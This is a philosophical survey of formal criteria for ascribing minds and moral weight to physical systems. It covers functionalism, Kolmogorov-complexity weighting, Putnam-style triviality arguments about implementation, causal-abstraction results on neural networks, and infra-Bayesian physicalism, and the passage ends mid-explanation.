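# Formal criteria for attributing minds and moral weight to physical systems

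## What a formal criterion for minds must decide

A formal criterion for minds is an exact rule that takes a description of part of the physical world and returns the mental states to ascribe to it, sometimes with a number for how much those states matter morally. Proposals draw on the philosophy of mind, utilitarian ethics (which ranks outcomes by total welfare) and algorithmic information theory (the study of the shortest programs that produce given objects). They are meant to supply information that physics leaves out. A complete physical description of a room lists the particles and fields in it and how they move, but not who is there or whether anyone is in pain.

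The gap is easiest to see in a model world. A cellular automaton is a set of cells, usually on a grid, each in one of a few states, which a fixed rule updates in steps. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, cells are either live or dead. The whole physics is that a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Caspar Oesterheld (2018) shows a snapshot of a busy Game of Life board and remarks that it is very unclear what the agents in it are or what they prefer. He starts with grids partly because they are easy to handle formally, and partly because the moral intuitions people form around their own lives are hard to apply to them.

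In his notation a world is a triple $(C, S, d)$. $C$ is a countable set of cells, possibly infinite; $S$ is the finite set of values a cell can take; and $d$ is the rule that turns each state of the whole world into the next. A *structure* is a finite set of cells together with their values, and structures serve as the world's objects. A five-by-five board has $2^{25}$ subsets of cells, so at every step it contains about 33.5 million overlapping structures. Suppose three live cells form a row in the middle of that board. Under the rule, the row becomes a column, then a row again, forever. The rule doesn't determine whether the object is the trio alone or the trio plus the dead cells around it, or whether that object "wants" to go on flipping.

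In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses "physical system" to mean any subset of the universe. His examples are a particular pilot's brain between 10:00 and 10:01, an aphid on a lettuce leaf, a web browser running on a computer, and one minute of a solar flare.

### Candidates, states and weights

A criterion can do up to three jobs in such a world. It can determine which of the 33.5 million structures to consider as candidates. It can ascribe states to a candidate, such as pain, delight or a preference for one future over another. It can also assign a candidate a moral weight, which is the number we multiply its welfare by before adding it to everyone else's.

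The question of which beings are moral patients is easily confused with the question of how much moral weight each one has. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) defines a moral patient as an entity that matters for its own sake. In a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser asks which beings are moral patients and leaves the question of weight for later. One of his examples shows how much weight can matter. Suppose a fixed sum of money would greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans, all of them moral patients. If each individual benefits equally, spending the money on the trout does more good than spending it on the humans, provided a trout has more than a hundredth of a human's moral weight.

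The classical utilitarian formulas take up very little of this work. Oesterheld compares two of them, one adapted from the economist John Harsanyi and one from J. Gips:

$$\sum_{n \in N} U_n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n \in N} w_n \cdot U_n$$

Here $N$ is a list of agents, $U_n$ is the utility of agent $n$ and $w_n$ is its weight. Both formulas take the list and the agents' utilities as given. Gips's version also includes a weight for each agent but does not specify the values of these weights.

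In game theory, players stand outside the game, choose moves and receive payoffs. The definition of the game specifies the players and their payoffs, as the rules of chess specify White and Black. Oesterheld calls this picture dualist because it places agents outside the physics. Real brains obey the same laws as everything around them, and preferences result from processes inside bodies. If agents are part of the physical world, we have to specify which objects count as agents and what utility function each of them has.

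A formal criterion could use a yes-or-no property, counting every living thing as one, or every person, or everything that can suffer. Oesterheld objects that all these notions seem very hard to define in binary terms for arbitrary physical systems. For example, the three flipping cells persist and restore their own pattern, but it isn't obvious whether a definition of "alive" should include them.

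Ascribing states also involves assigning weights, whether or not anyone intends it. A utility function $u$ and its double $2u$ represent the same preferences, but the double counts twice as much in a sum. Suppose Ann's utilities for histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 1 and 0, while Bob's are 0 and 0.8. The totals are 1 for $h_1$ and 0.8 for $h_2$, so $h_1$ wins. Doubling Bob's numbers doesn't change his preferences, but $h_2$ then wins by 1.6 to 1. Economists know this as the problem of comparing utility between persons. Oesterheld sets it aside, hoping that applying the same procedure to everyone is fair enough. That may be right, but the procedure then determines the moral weights and should be judged on whether those weights are right.

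### Role or material

Many of the proposals for ascribing mental states rest on functionalism, the view that a state's causal or computational role makes it the mental state it is, whatever the material. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the simplest version with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In state S1, a dime produces a Coke and the machine stays in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and moves it to S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. S1 and S2 are defined entirely by these relations to the coins, the Cokes and each other, so they could be states of gears or relays. No functionalist thinks that the machine wants a nickel, but this version of functionalism holds that pain is a state of the same kind, defined by a vastly larger table of inputs, outputs and transitions.

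Functionalism requires a system to have the right inner states between its inputs and outputs, whereas under behaviourism only the inputs and outputs matter. Functionalism's main rival ties the mind to particular physical traits and identifies pain with a certain type of bodily state. The stock example is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, though this is neurologically crude.

Block calls a theory *chauvinist* if it denies mental states to systems that have them, and *liberal* if it attributes them to systems that don't. Functionalists accuse the physical-trait view of chauvinism, because it excludes creatures that have minds but no brains, and they accuse behaviourism of liberalism. Block argues that functionalism has both problems, and that they appear when a functionalist specifies what counts as an input or an output. If inputs and outputs are nerve impulses, no machine without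 neurons can qualify. If they are movements of arms and legs, snake-like creatures are excluded. If anything can count, a rich enough sheik could take over Bolivia's economy and arrange its credits and debits to mirror the transitions in his own mind, and functionalism would have to attribute his mental states to the economy. Block takes it as given that the economy has no mental states.

Block also has a more general argument. A person too badly burned to move might communicate by modulating their brain waves in Morse code, in which case the brain itself is part of the output device. If mental states have no single physical description, as functionalists insist, then outputs of this kind have none either. Block claims only that this shifts the burden of proof. That seems right, because he has shown that the known ways of specifying inputs fail but has left open whether a better one exists.

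Tomasik borrows the two words as neutral labels for kinds of theory. *Chauvinist functionalism* specifies what sort of thing can be an input or output, while *liberal functionalism* doesn't. He combines this distinction with a second one, whether a system must match a known example exactly or only resemble it. If the only known example is one human being, the options are roughly as follows.

| What the criterion checks | Exact match | Loose match |
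|---|---|---|
| Physical traits | Only the recorded physical events themselves | Anything with the chosen trait, such as firing C-fibres |
| Role, with inputs and outputs of a set kind | That person, perhaps some cyborg versions | Many animals |
| Role, with any inputs and outputs | Full digital emulations as well, and very weakly some chance processes | People, animals, computer programs, perhaps crude physical processes |

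Tomasik leans towards the bottom right-hand corner. The bottom row is also the most exposed to triviality arguments, on which almost every physical system carries out almost every computation if the rules of interpretation are loose enough. (An interpretation maps the states of a physical system to the states of a computation or a mind.) A natural defence is to discount contrived interpretations, which requires a measure of contrivance.

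### Measuring simplicity

The usual candidate is Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$, to a first approximation, as the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. For example, a Game of Life board of 40 by 40 cells can be written as a string of 1,600 zeros and ones. A short program can print the string if the live cells form a chequerboard, but if each cell was set by a coin toss, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string that prints it. Fewer than $2^{1590}$ programs are shorter than 1,590 bits, and there are $2^{1600}$ boards, so fewer than one board in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

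The universal prior turns these lengths into weights. The idea is Ray Solomonoff's, and *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* describes it with a universal computer that reads fair coin flips where its program should be. A particular program of length $|p|$ comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. In the version for finite strings, the weight of $x$ is therefore

$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

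where $U$ is the computer. (No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.) Up to constant factors this equals $2^{-K(x)}$, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes. Each extra bit halves the weight. If one interpretation of a brain takes 100 bits to specify and another takes 130, the shorter gets about a billion times the weight of the longer. For *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, this makes $K$ a suitable way to quantify Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

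All of these lengths are relative to a reference machine $U$, the universal computer that runs the programs. By the invariance theorem, switching to another universal machine $V$ changes every length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$, and so changes every weight by at most a constant factor. Some program of $c$ bits makes $V$ imitate $U$, so putting those $c$ bits in front of any program for $U$ gives a program for $V$ with the same output. Hence $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c$, and the same argument works in the other direction.

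How reassuring this is depends on the size of the constant. For the earlier interpretations of 100 and 130 bits, if the constant is 10, the lengths on the new machine are at most 110 and at least 120, so the order stays the same. If the constant is 20, the lengths could be 120 and 110, which reverses the order. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the constant between two ordinary programming languages may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) warns that in practice it can be arbitrarily large. Andrey Kolmogorov, in a remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), supposed that "reasonable" machines would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. But even a difference of one hundred bits changes the weight by a factor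 of about $10^{30}$.

When predicting a long sequence, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, so with enough data the choice hardly matters, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). But nobody can observe how much an aphid matters and correct an estimate of its moral weight, so any effect of the choice of machine on that estimate remains. Allowing only natural machines, say those that some agreed machine can imitate with a short program, just moves the choice to the agreed machine, as the same work observes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a partial solution. Choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and it may be easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

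### A fact to find or an attitude to make precise

How serious a problem an arbitrary choice of machine is depends on what one thinks a criterion is for. Realists hold that there is a fact about which systems are conscious, and that a criterion is a hypothesis about that fact. *Consciousness Realism* takes this view. It argues that joy and pain go with different patterns of activity in particular brain structures, which gives good reason to doubt that rocks or plants have complex experiences, and that uncovering the physical basis in detail remains a large research project. A realist should be troubled if a criterion's answer varies with the programming language, because how much something hurts can't depend on which language a philosopher prefers.

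Tomasik, by contrast, holds that there is only physics, and that emotions are concepts people apply to parts of it. He wants a "sentience classifier", a procedure that takes in the physics of, say, a brain at a joyful moment and returns labels such as "joy" and "elation" with a value such as +100. People already classify minds roughly by intuition, and a formal classifier would make this explicit and less parochial. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), he borrows the term "phenomenal stance" from Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack for the ordinary habit of seeing minds with feelings, and contrasts it with Daniel Dennett's "physical stance", in which one sees atoms and flowing ions. Jack and his coauthors give the idea some psychological support, arguing that humans have a specialised mental system for thinking about experience, and that this system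 produces the illusion of a gulf between consciousness and science. *Consciousness Semanticism* (2022) also disputes that there is a fact of the matter about which entities are conscious.

On the attitude reading, the choice of reference machine is one more judgement among many, uncomfortable but legitimate. This doesn't make every judgement equally acceptable. Tomasik imagines someone who scores a minute of drowning at −50 and a minute of burning at −400, then builds a classifier from such examples. Because of what the brain is doing, the classifier rates drowning as far worse than they had supposed, and they may then change their mind about it. Tomasik thinks the physical stance also needs correcting, since a person who sees only mechanism may start to value brains for being intricate, so he looks for a balance between the two stances.

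The same formula can be used under either reading, and much of the argument over particular formulas doesn't depend on which reading one accepts. But the readings differ on what would make a criterion wrong. A realist holds that a criterion could satisfy everyone and still be false, while Tomasik holds that it fails only if people would reject its verdicts after learning more and thinking longer. Muehlhauser's report accommodates both views by letting a "moral judgment" mean a best guess either about the moral facts or about what one would value if better informed.

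### Two tests

Under either reading, one can check whether a criterion agrees with considered judgements about familiar systems. Muehlhauser treats it as firm that a healthy adult human is a moral patient and a rock is not. Among the many open cases, he lists bees, Venus flytraps, companies, and the nerve network of the human gut, which has about five times as many neurons as a rat's brain. The judgements must be considered because first reactions are poor evidence. A human-like face makes people readier to see a mind, though few would defend faces as a criterion. Muehlhauser describes a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. It looked nonchalant to him, and he first thought it must feel nothing, but then he reflected that a crab in agony might look like this. Some judgements that seem firm are also disputed. Block rules out a mind in the Bolivian economy, whereas Tomasik would give such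 a system a very low but nonzero weight. Mistaken judgements can do harm in either direction. Long and colleagues point to the animals that people harm after mistaking subjects for objects, and they think over-attributing minds or moral weight to AI systems could also do grave harm.

The other test is whether a criterion gives sensible results as the world shrinks or grows. On the five-by-five board with its three flipping cells, it should ideally find almost no mind. Adding a row and a column of dead cells leaves those three cells unchanged but raises the number of structures from 33.5 million to about 69 billion. A criterion that gives every structure the same small weight would find about two thousand times as much mind in the larger world, and all of the increase would come from empty space. Oesterheld, whose rule sums over every structure at every step, concedes that trivial agents with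 trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, and that the rule is too hard to compute for anyone to check easily. In an infinite world the sum may not converge, and its value can depend on the order of the terms.

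## When a physical system carries out a computation

To apply a functionalist criterion for minds, we first have to determine which computations a system performs. A pocket calculator adds numbers and a puddle doesn't, but it is hard to state a rule that distinguishes them. *Implementation* is the relation that holds when a physical system really carries out a given computation. On the simplest account, described in *Computation in Physical Systems* (Schweizer 2019), a system implements a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states makes the physical changes match the computational ones. Engineers rely on such mappings when they describe a parking-ticket dispenser as a simple machine with a few states, without opening it up. But the account puts no limit on the mapping, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1988 that this makes a very wide range of systems count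 as performing computations.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A finite-state automaton has a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each. (Block's Coke machine is an automaton whose table also depends on inputs.) Putnam started with automata that take no input. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary open system implements all of them. The argument can be laid out as four assumptions:

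1. An open system never returns to exactly the same total state, because light, gravity and other influences from a changing world keep reaching it.
2. Physical fields are continuous, so conditions at a system's boundary constrain what is inside it. Putnam uses this to argue that physical law and the boundary conditions together take the system from each state to the next, so that the earlier state causes the later one.
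3. Any collection of physical states is itself a physical state. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ are states of a rock, so is "$r_1$ or $r_3$".
4. A system implements an automaton over some period if it passes through states that correspond to the automaton's states in the right order, each causing the next.

Consider a rock from noon to 12:04 and an automaton that only alternates between two states, in the order A, B, A, B. Let $r_1$ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, $r_2$ the set for the second minute, and so on. By assumption 1, no total state belongs to two of these sets. Define A as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$".

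| Minute | Rock | Alternating automaton | Another automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r_1$ | A | C |
| 2 | $r_2$ | B | D |
| 3 | $r_3$ | A | D |
| 4 | $r_4$ | B | D |

During those four minutes the rock goes from A to B and from B to A, as the table of the alternating automaton requires. Under the mapping in the last column, the same rock implements an automaton that moves from C to D and stays there. That mapping depends on assumption 1, because if the rock had been in the same total state in minutes 1 and 3, that state would have to be both C and D. A longer run, even one of a billion steps, can be mapped onto the same four minutes by dividing them into shorter intervals.

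Requiring the right inputs and outputs excludes rocks, which can't answer questions. But Putnam argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs still implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs, because the same relabelling works on its inner states. Functionalists relied on inner states to distinguish their view from behaviourism, and if Putnam is right, they no longer can.

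In 1990 John Searle claimed that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, a word processor. Searle didn't argue for the claim, but Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996. Schweizer notes that Copeland recognised the proof as essentially an objection Newman had made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman objected that we learn almost nothing about a collection of things from being told that *some* relation with a given structure holds among them, because such a relation always exists if the collection is large enough. Copeland went on to reject the simple mapping account.

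Tomasik's version, on Reducing Suffering, uses a small Turing machine (a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that needs only three squares of tape. Five numbers describe the machine at any moment: the three symbols, its internal state and the position of its head. Tomasik pairs these numbers with five gas molecules at three moments. For example, if molecule 3 is at position (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001), this "means" that the third square contains a 0. The full dictionary has fifteen entries, and only someone who already knew how the computation went could write it. Paul Almond has suggested that a single electron could replace the molecules. Tomasik is unsure, because implementation usually requires each computational state to have its own physical state.

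If minds are computations and rocks carry out all computations, then rocks have minds like ours. Searle and Putnam took this as a reason to reject the computational theory of mind. Most of the theory's defenders have instead looked for restrictions on which mappings from physical states to computational states count as carrying out a computation.

### Reliable transitions and structured states

David Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock doesn't follow the automaton's table, because the mapping only labels the states the rock actually went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have gone into a different state, which has no label. In a passage that Reducing Suffering quotes, Chalmers requires the transitions to be reliable, meaning they would still have happened under slightly different conditions. He also requires counterfactual robustness, meaning the system would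 have followed the computation if its inputs or states had been different.

Tomasik illustrates robustness with a program that depends on the weather in London. If it is windy, Santa Claus goes to New York, and otherwise the Earth goes round the sun. On a still day the Earth does go round the sun, so the world has "run" one branch of the program. But wind wouldn't have brought Santa to New York, which is a good reason not to take the interpretation seriously.

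These requirements rule out the bare rock, but Chalmers found in 1996 that they are still too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock that keeps time under all conditions and a dial with two settings. Suppose also that an automaton has two separate loops, one alternating between A and B and the other between C and D. We can label successive clock readings A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The automaton's whole table then holds reliably from every starting state, although the clock only ticks and the dial never moves.

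Chalmers's remedy was to require more structure inside each state. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of part-states, such as the bits in a computer's memory, and the table gives each part's next value as a function of the others. An implementation must assign each part to a distinct part of the physical system. Suppose an automaton has two bits, $x$ and $y$, and swaps them at every step. We could assign $x$ to the left half of the rock and $y$ to the right half, and label the history of each half so that together they match a run of the automaton. But the swap must also happen for combinations that never occurred, for example with the left half as it was at 12:02 and the right half as it was at 12:01. Nothing in the rock would make its halves exchange their labelled values. An automaton with 1,000 bits has about $10^{301}$ combined states, and a mapping with only 2,000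 labels, two per bit, must give the correct next state for all of them.

This is probably the best purely structural answer to Putnam. It depends almost entirely on the combinations that don't occur, so it is only as good as the case for counterfactual robustness. It also leaves choices open. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, lists three: where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, which features to treat as inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. For example, a device that computes "or" computes "and" instead if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, although no causal or counterfactual fact about it changes. A functionalist can accept that ambiguity because the two descriptions have the same structure under different names. The choice of boundary is harder to dismiss. Percy imagines a laptop that displays a maths question, which a robot reads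 and answers aloud for a blind user. It is unclear whether the relevant computation ends at the laptop's screen or at the robot's voice.

Schweizer rejects the causal and counterfactual requirements. He points out that Alan Turing's original model of computation was a person following instructions with pencil and paper. One example is a machine with four instructions that adds a 1 to a row of 1s. Schweizer starts from 01100, which stands for 2, and writes out each step until he reaches 01110, which stands for 3. No written line causes the next, but he still considers the written sequence a computation. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, he describes a person who flips a coin before each step and follows the rule only on heads. If every flip comes up heads, Schweizer says, the person has still carried out the computation.

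The pencil-and-paper case seems weaker than he thinks. The person and the paper together form a system that does follow the instructions reliably and would have turned three 1s into four. The lucky coin-flipper is harder, because we have to say either that luck can make a computation real or that a flawless run wasn't a computation.

Schweizer also asks how many untried inputs a system must be able to handle to count as computing. No physical device can handle all the inputs of an abstract Turing machine. A six-digit calculator can't add a million to a million, but we still say it adds. He sees no principled cut-off, and notes that Mark Bishop has extended Putnam's construction to any finite set of counterfactuals chosen in advance. This shows that robustness comes in degrees, but the degrees may still matter, since the calculator handles about a trillion pairs of numbers under one fixed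 mapping. Schweizer himself thinks the main problem with Putnam-style mappings is that people construct them after the fact, from answers they already know.

### Deleting the branches that never run

Bishop's main argument against robustness concerns a robot controlled by an automaton, with input that we know in advance. Suppose we delete a part of the automaton that the robot never enters on that input. If robustness is necessary for consciousness, the deletion can change what the robot feels, even though nothing that happens in the run changes. Adding a section of nonsense that the robot never enters could also change its experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem among fourteen objections to digital consciousness, and describes it as a mismatch between computation, which depends on counterfactuals, and consciousness,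 which doesn't.

Tomasik restates the argument with an ordinary program. Suppose R is a complex Python program that is conscious by Chalmers's standards, and we run it on a particular input X. On input X, each variable in R takes a definite value, and writing those values into the code gives R'. Many conditionals in R' then have only one possible outcome, and deleting the unused branches gives R''. For example, suppose R contains the instruction "if the pressure reading is above 5, withdraw the arm; otherwise reach forward", and on input X the reading is 7. In R' the number 7 is part of the code, and in R'' only "withdraw the arm" remains. R'' performs roughly the same logical operations as R did on X, minus the overhead of branching, yet it is less conscious under a strict robustness requirement.

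A defender of robustness can reply that R and R'' do differ during the run. R compares the reading with 5 and holds instructions for both outcomes in memory, while R'' does neither. If mental states are defined by what they would lead to, it isn't strange that removing a disposition changes the state, just as reinforcing a vase makes it less fragile even if nobody drops it. But this reply is harder to defend for a machine Tim Maudlin described in 1989, whose counterfactual behaviour all comes from auxiliary machinery that stands idle throughout the run. Jamming that machinery would destroy the robustness without changing anything the active parts do.

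Another reply is that the pruning needn't stop at R''. We could replace each remaining addition or comparison with its stored result, and then replace the whole program with a recording of its outputs. If an experience depends only on what happens in a single run, we need some other reason for saying that the recording lacks it. Robustness provides a reason, since the program gradually loses its ability to respond to anything. One can accept this and still believe that R'' has lost nothing important, because R'' does the intermediate work and the recording doesn't. (The unfolding argument against integrated information theory raises a related problem about networks with the same behaviour and different wiring.)

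Tomasik prefers to treat robustness as one consideration that raises or lowers the weight of an interpretation. This is easy for him because he doesn't think there is a further fact about how conscious R'' is, and he says he would otherwise face "some big headaches". A realist who makes robustness a matter of degree has to say that deleting idle code makes a system slightly less conscious, which is hard to believe.

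If we drop the robustness requirement entirely, the rock again counts as carrying out a computation, unless another criterion excludes it. One such criterion could be the simplicity of the mapping from physical states to computational ones. R'' running on a laptop has a simple and uniform mapping from voltages to bits, while WordStar in a wall needs an enormous list of special cases.

### Natural states and cheap mappings

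Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes "a gradient distinction between more and less natural realizations" among systems that already have the right inputs and outputs. A range of voltages is a fairly natural state, but "whatever the rock was doing in minute 1 or minute 3" is not, because the rock's states in those two minutes have nothing in common except the label.

It is hard to say what makes a state natural. Putting one atom next to another is a natural way to compute 1 + 1 = 2. A digital machine that takes 0001 and 0001 and returns 0010 also computes this sum if we read the digits in the usual way. If we read them from right to left, it takes 8 and 8 and returns 4, and if we instead swap 0 and 1, it takes 14 and 14 and returns 13. It would be odd if these other readings made the machine a worse adder than the two atoms. Reducing Suffering reports Godfrey-Smith's own concern that some criteria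 of naturalness bring back the chauvinism about materials that functionalism was meant to avoid.

Tomasik adds that gerrymandering isn't a problem only for functionalism. Any large enough block of marble contains the shape of a table, if we mentally carve it out, and almost any matter contains the shape of a C-fibre in the same way. We still think being a table has to do with structure, and we call some things tables more naturally than others. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses Putnam's theorem to refute functionalism outright, but it doesn't supply the standard of naturalness that a formal criterion needs.

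The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a more exact restriction on how much computing the mapping itself may do. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. To use it, they would have to translate a chess position into a state of the water, then translate a later state back into a move. Aaronson's test is whether the waterfall helps. If they could choose equally good moves with no more effort without the waterfall, then they, rather than the waterfall, are playing chess.

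A mapping can supply the whole answer that a physical system appears to compute. Suppose the correct move is 1010 in binary and the rock's state is 0110. Comparing the two strings digit by digit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, gives the key 1100. Applying the key to the rock's state by the same rule gives back 1010, so the rock appears to have computed the correct move. But we had to know the move to compute the key, and a different key could have produced any other move from the same state.

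This test seems to identify what is wrong with the wall. It also handles R'' better than robustness does, because reading R'' off a laptop takes very little computing. It still has trouble with simple minds, because even a modest mapping could do all of a simple computation, so the limit has to be lower for them. The usual complexity classes don't provide such a limit, because they describe how difficulty grows over infinitely many inputs, whereas a brain between 10:00 and 10:01 is one finite case. Encryption raises another problem. Suppose a computer emulates a person while working entirely on encrypted data, and somebody elsewhere then destroys the key. Decoding the computer's states is now practically impossible, but it is hard to believe that destroying the key ended the computation. One can reply that a mapping that is short and quick to run still exists, since the key is short, even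 if nobody can find it. The limit then applies to the mapping's length and running time, not to the difficulty of finding it.

### An experiment with unrestricted mappings

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a practical version of the same problem when they try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. A popular method, *causal abstraction*, tests a proposed algorithm by intervening on the network. Suppose the algorithm stores an intermediate value, such as whether two inputs are equal. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activity that supposedly encodes this value with the corresponding activity from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The method therefore requires a kind of counterfactual robustness. But the researcher must first choose an *alignment map*, which translates a layer's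 activity into variables that can be swapped.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions. The network must solve the task, and its inputs must be countable, as sentences are. No layer may lose information about the input, and for each output, every layer must have some possible activity that would produce it. The network must also have room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

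The last assumption is that the network and the algorithm already give the same answers on ordinary inputs. Given that, the theorem makes it trivial to claim that the network also carries out the algorithm's inner steps, but it doesn't make a chess program out of an arbitrary network. This is very close to Putnam's conclusion that a functionalist who allows any mapping ends up a behaviourist, and here it holds even under a test that includes interventions. (The interventions only use values that actual inputs can produce, as researchers normally do when they apply the method.) The other assumptions are idealisations. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely preserve all information about their input when randomly initialised, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that some assumptions fail in some settings.

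Their experiments go beyond the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to judge whether the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear alignment maps, the fit to two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stored the relevant values there. With flexible non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the fit exceeded 80% on this yes-or-no task. The fit to a third algorithm stayed at about 50% with both kinds of map, which they attribute to maps that weren't flexible enough.

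Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and picks the other. Of the four model sizes tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map fitted well only by the end of training, and its fit roughly followed the model's ability at the task. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted almost perfectly from the start.

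These maps had partly memorised their training material, and they fit poorly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Requiring a mapping to work on new cases would therefore exclude at least some of the spurious alignments, for much the same reason that we should distrust a mapping made after the fact. Linear maps succeeded in tracking what the network had learned, which also suggests that simple mappings are informative. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Allowing only linear maps works if networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always.

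### Implementation as something an observer ascribes

Schweizer thinks the search for the correct restriction is a mistake. He compares computation to being a table rather than to being water. Human practices determine what counts as a table, although whether a given thing meets that standard may be objective. He also argues that computation involves rules that a system can break, and that physics has no such rules. A laptop on fire stops running Microsoft Word correctly while its atoms go on obeying the laws of nature, so it malfunctions only relative to what we wanted it to do.

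On this view, the proposed restrictions separate useful implementations from useless ones. We want computers to be automatic and reliable, to work on many inputs, and to give us information we didn't have when we chose the mapping. A wall meets none of these requirements. In his earlier paper, Schweizer argues that two equally good interpretations of one machine are enough to show that there is no fact about which computation it "really" performs, so his conclusion doesn't depend on Putnam's extreme claim that every system implements everything.

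The view that a system computes only relative to an observer works well for laptops, which have users, but Percy points out that it causes trouble for anyone trying to explain consciousness by computation. If a brain computes only relative to an observer, and consciousness consists in computing, then the observer's own consciousness requires another observer, and so on. It would also follow that I could change whether you are conscious by interpreting you differently. Percy argues that every version of the computational theory he examined has to weaken at least one of three attractive features, though he doesn't conclude that such theories are hopeless. The features are that consciousness has effects, that it doesn't depend on a particular material, and that only a modest share of physical systems have it.

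The regress threatens realists about consciousness. Tomasik already holds that people ascribe both computations and minds, so for him an observer's interpretation doesn't create any inner experience in the system. He still has to choose how to ascribe both, and he needs to restrict the mappings or weight them to avoid valuing every rock as highly as a person.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

All the proposals so far start with a computation and a physical system and ask whether some mapping between them is good enough. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead starts with a theory of the world and works out which programs the world runs. Kosoy and Appel wanted to describe an ideal agent that regards itself as part of the universe. Such an agent can find itself by asking where the universe is running the agent's source code.

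The theory has two main ingredients, a finite set $\Phi$ of possible physical states of the universe and a set $\Gamma$ of possible facts about computation. If $R$ is the set of programs and $\Sigma$ the set of outputs, then $\Gamma = \Sigma^R$, so each element of $\Gamma$ assigns an output to every program. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about what programs output ($\Gamma$) and what the physical world is like ($\Phi$).

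$\Theta$ isn't a single probability distribution. It is a set of them, closed under mixing, and it also contains every smaller measure obtained by removing some of the probability. An agent scores a loss function $f$ by the worst case in the set:

$$\Theta(f) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \theta(f)$$

where $\theta(f)$ is the expected loss under $\theta$. This is the "infra-Bayesian" part. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy says that she and her collaborators developed it for situations where an agent can't assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Some of the agent's uncertainty is then *Knightian*, meaning that it has a range of possibilities with no probabilities attached.

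The central operation is the *bridge transform*, which Kosoy and Appel describe as roughly determining which computations the physical universe executes. It adds a set $\alpha \subseteq \Gamma$ to each possible situation. This is the set of computational facts that are compatible with what is physically manifest. If $\alpha$ is all of $\Gamma$, the world reveals nothing about any program's output, and so runs none of them. If $\alpha$ contains only the true facts $y$, the world runs everything. In symbols, for measures $\theta$ on triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ with $y \in \alpha$ and $x \in \Phi$,

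$$\theta \in \mathrm{Br}(\Theta) \iff \mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi}\,\chi\,(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \in \Theta \quad \text{for every } s : \Gamma \to \Gamma$$

To apply the formula to a situation, we replace the true facts $y$ with other facts $s(y)$, leaving $\alpha$ and the physical state unchanged. If $s(y)$ isn't in $\alpha$, we discard the case (using $\chi$). Otherwise we drop $\alpha$ (using $\mathrm{pr}$) and check whether the hypothesis still allows the result.

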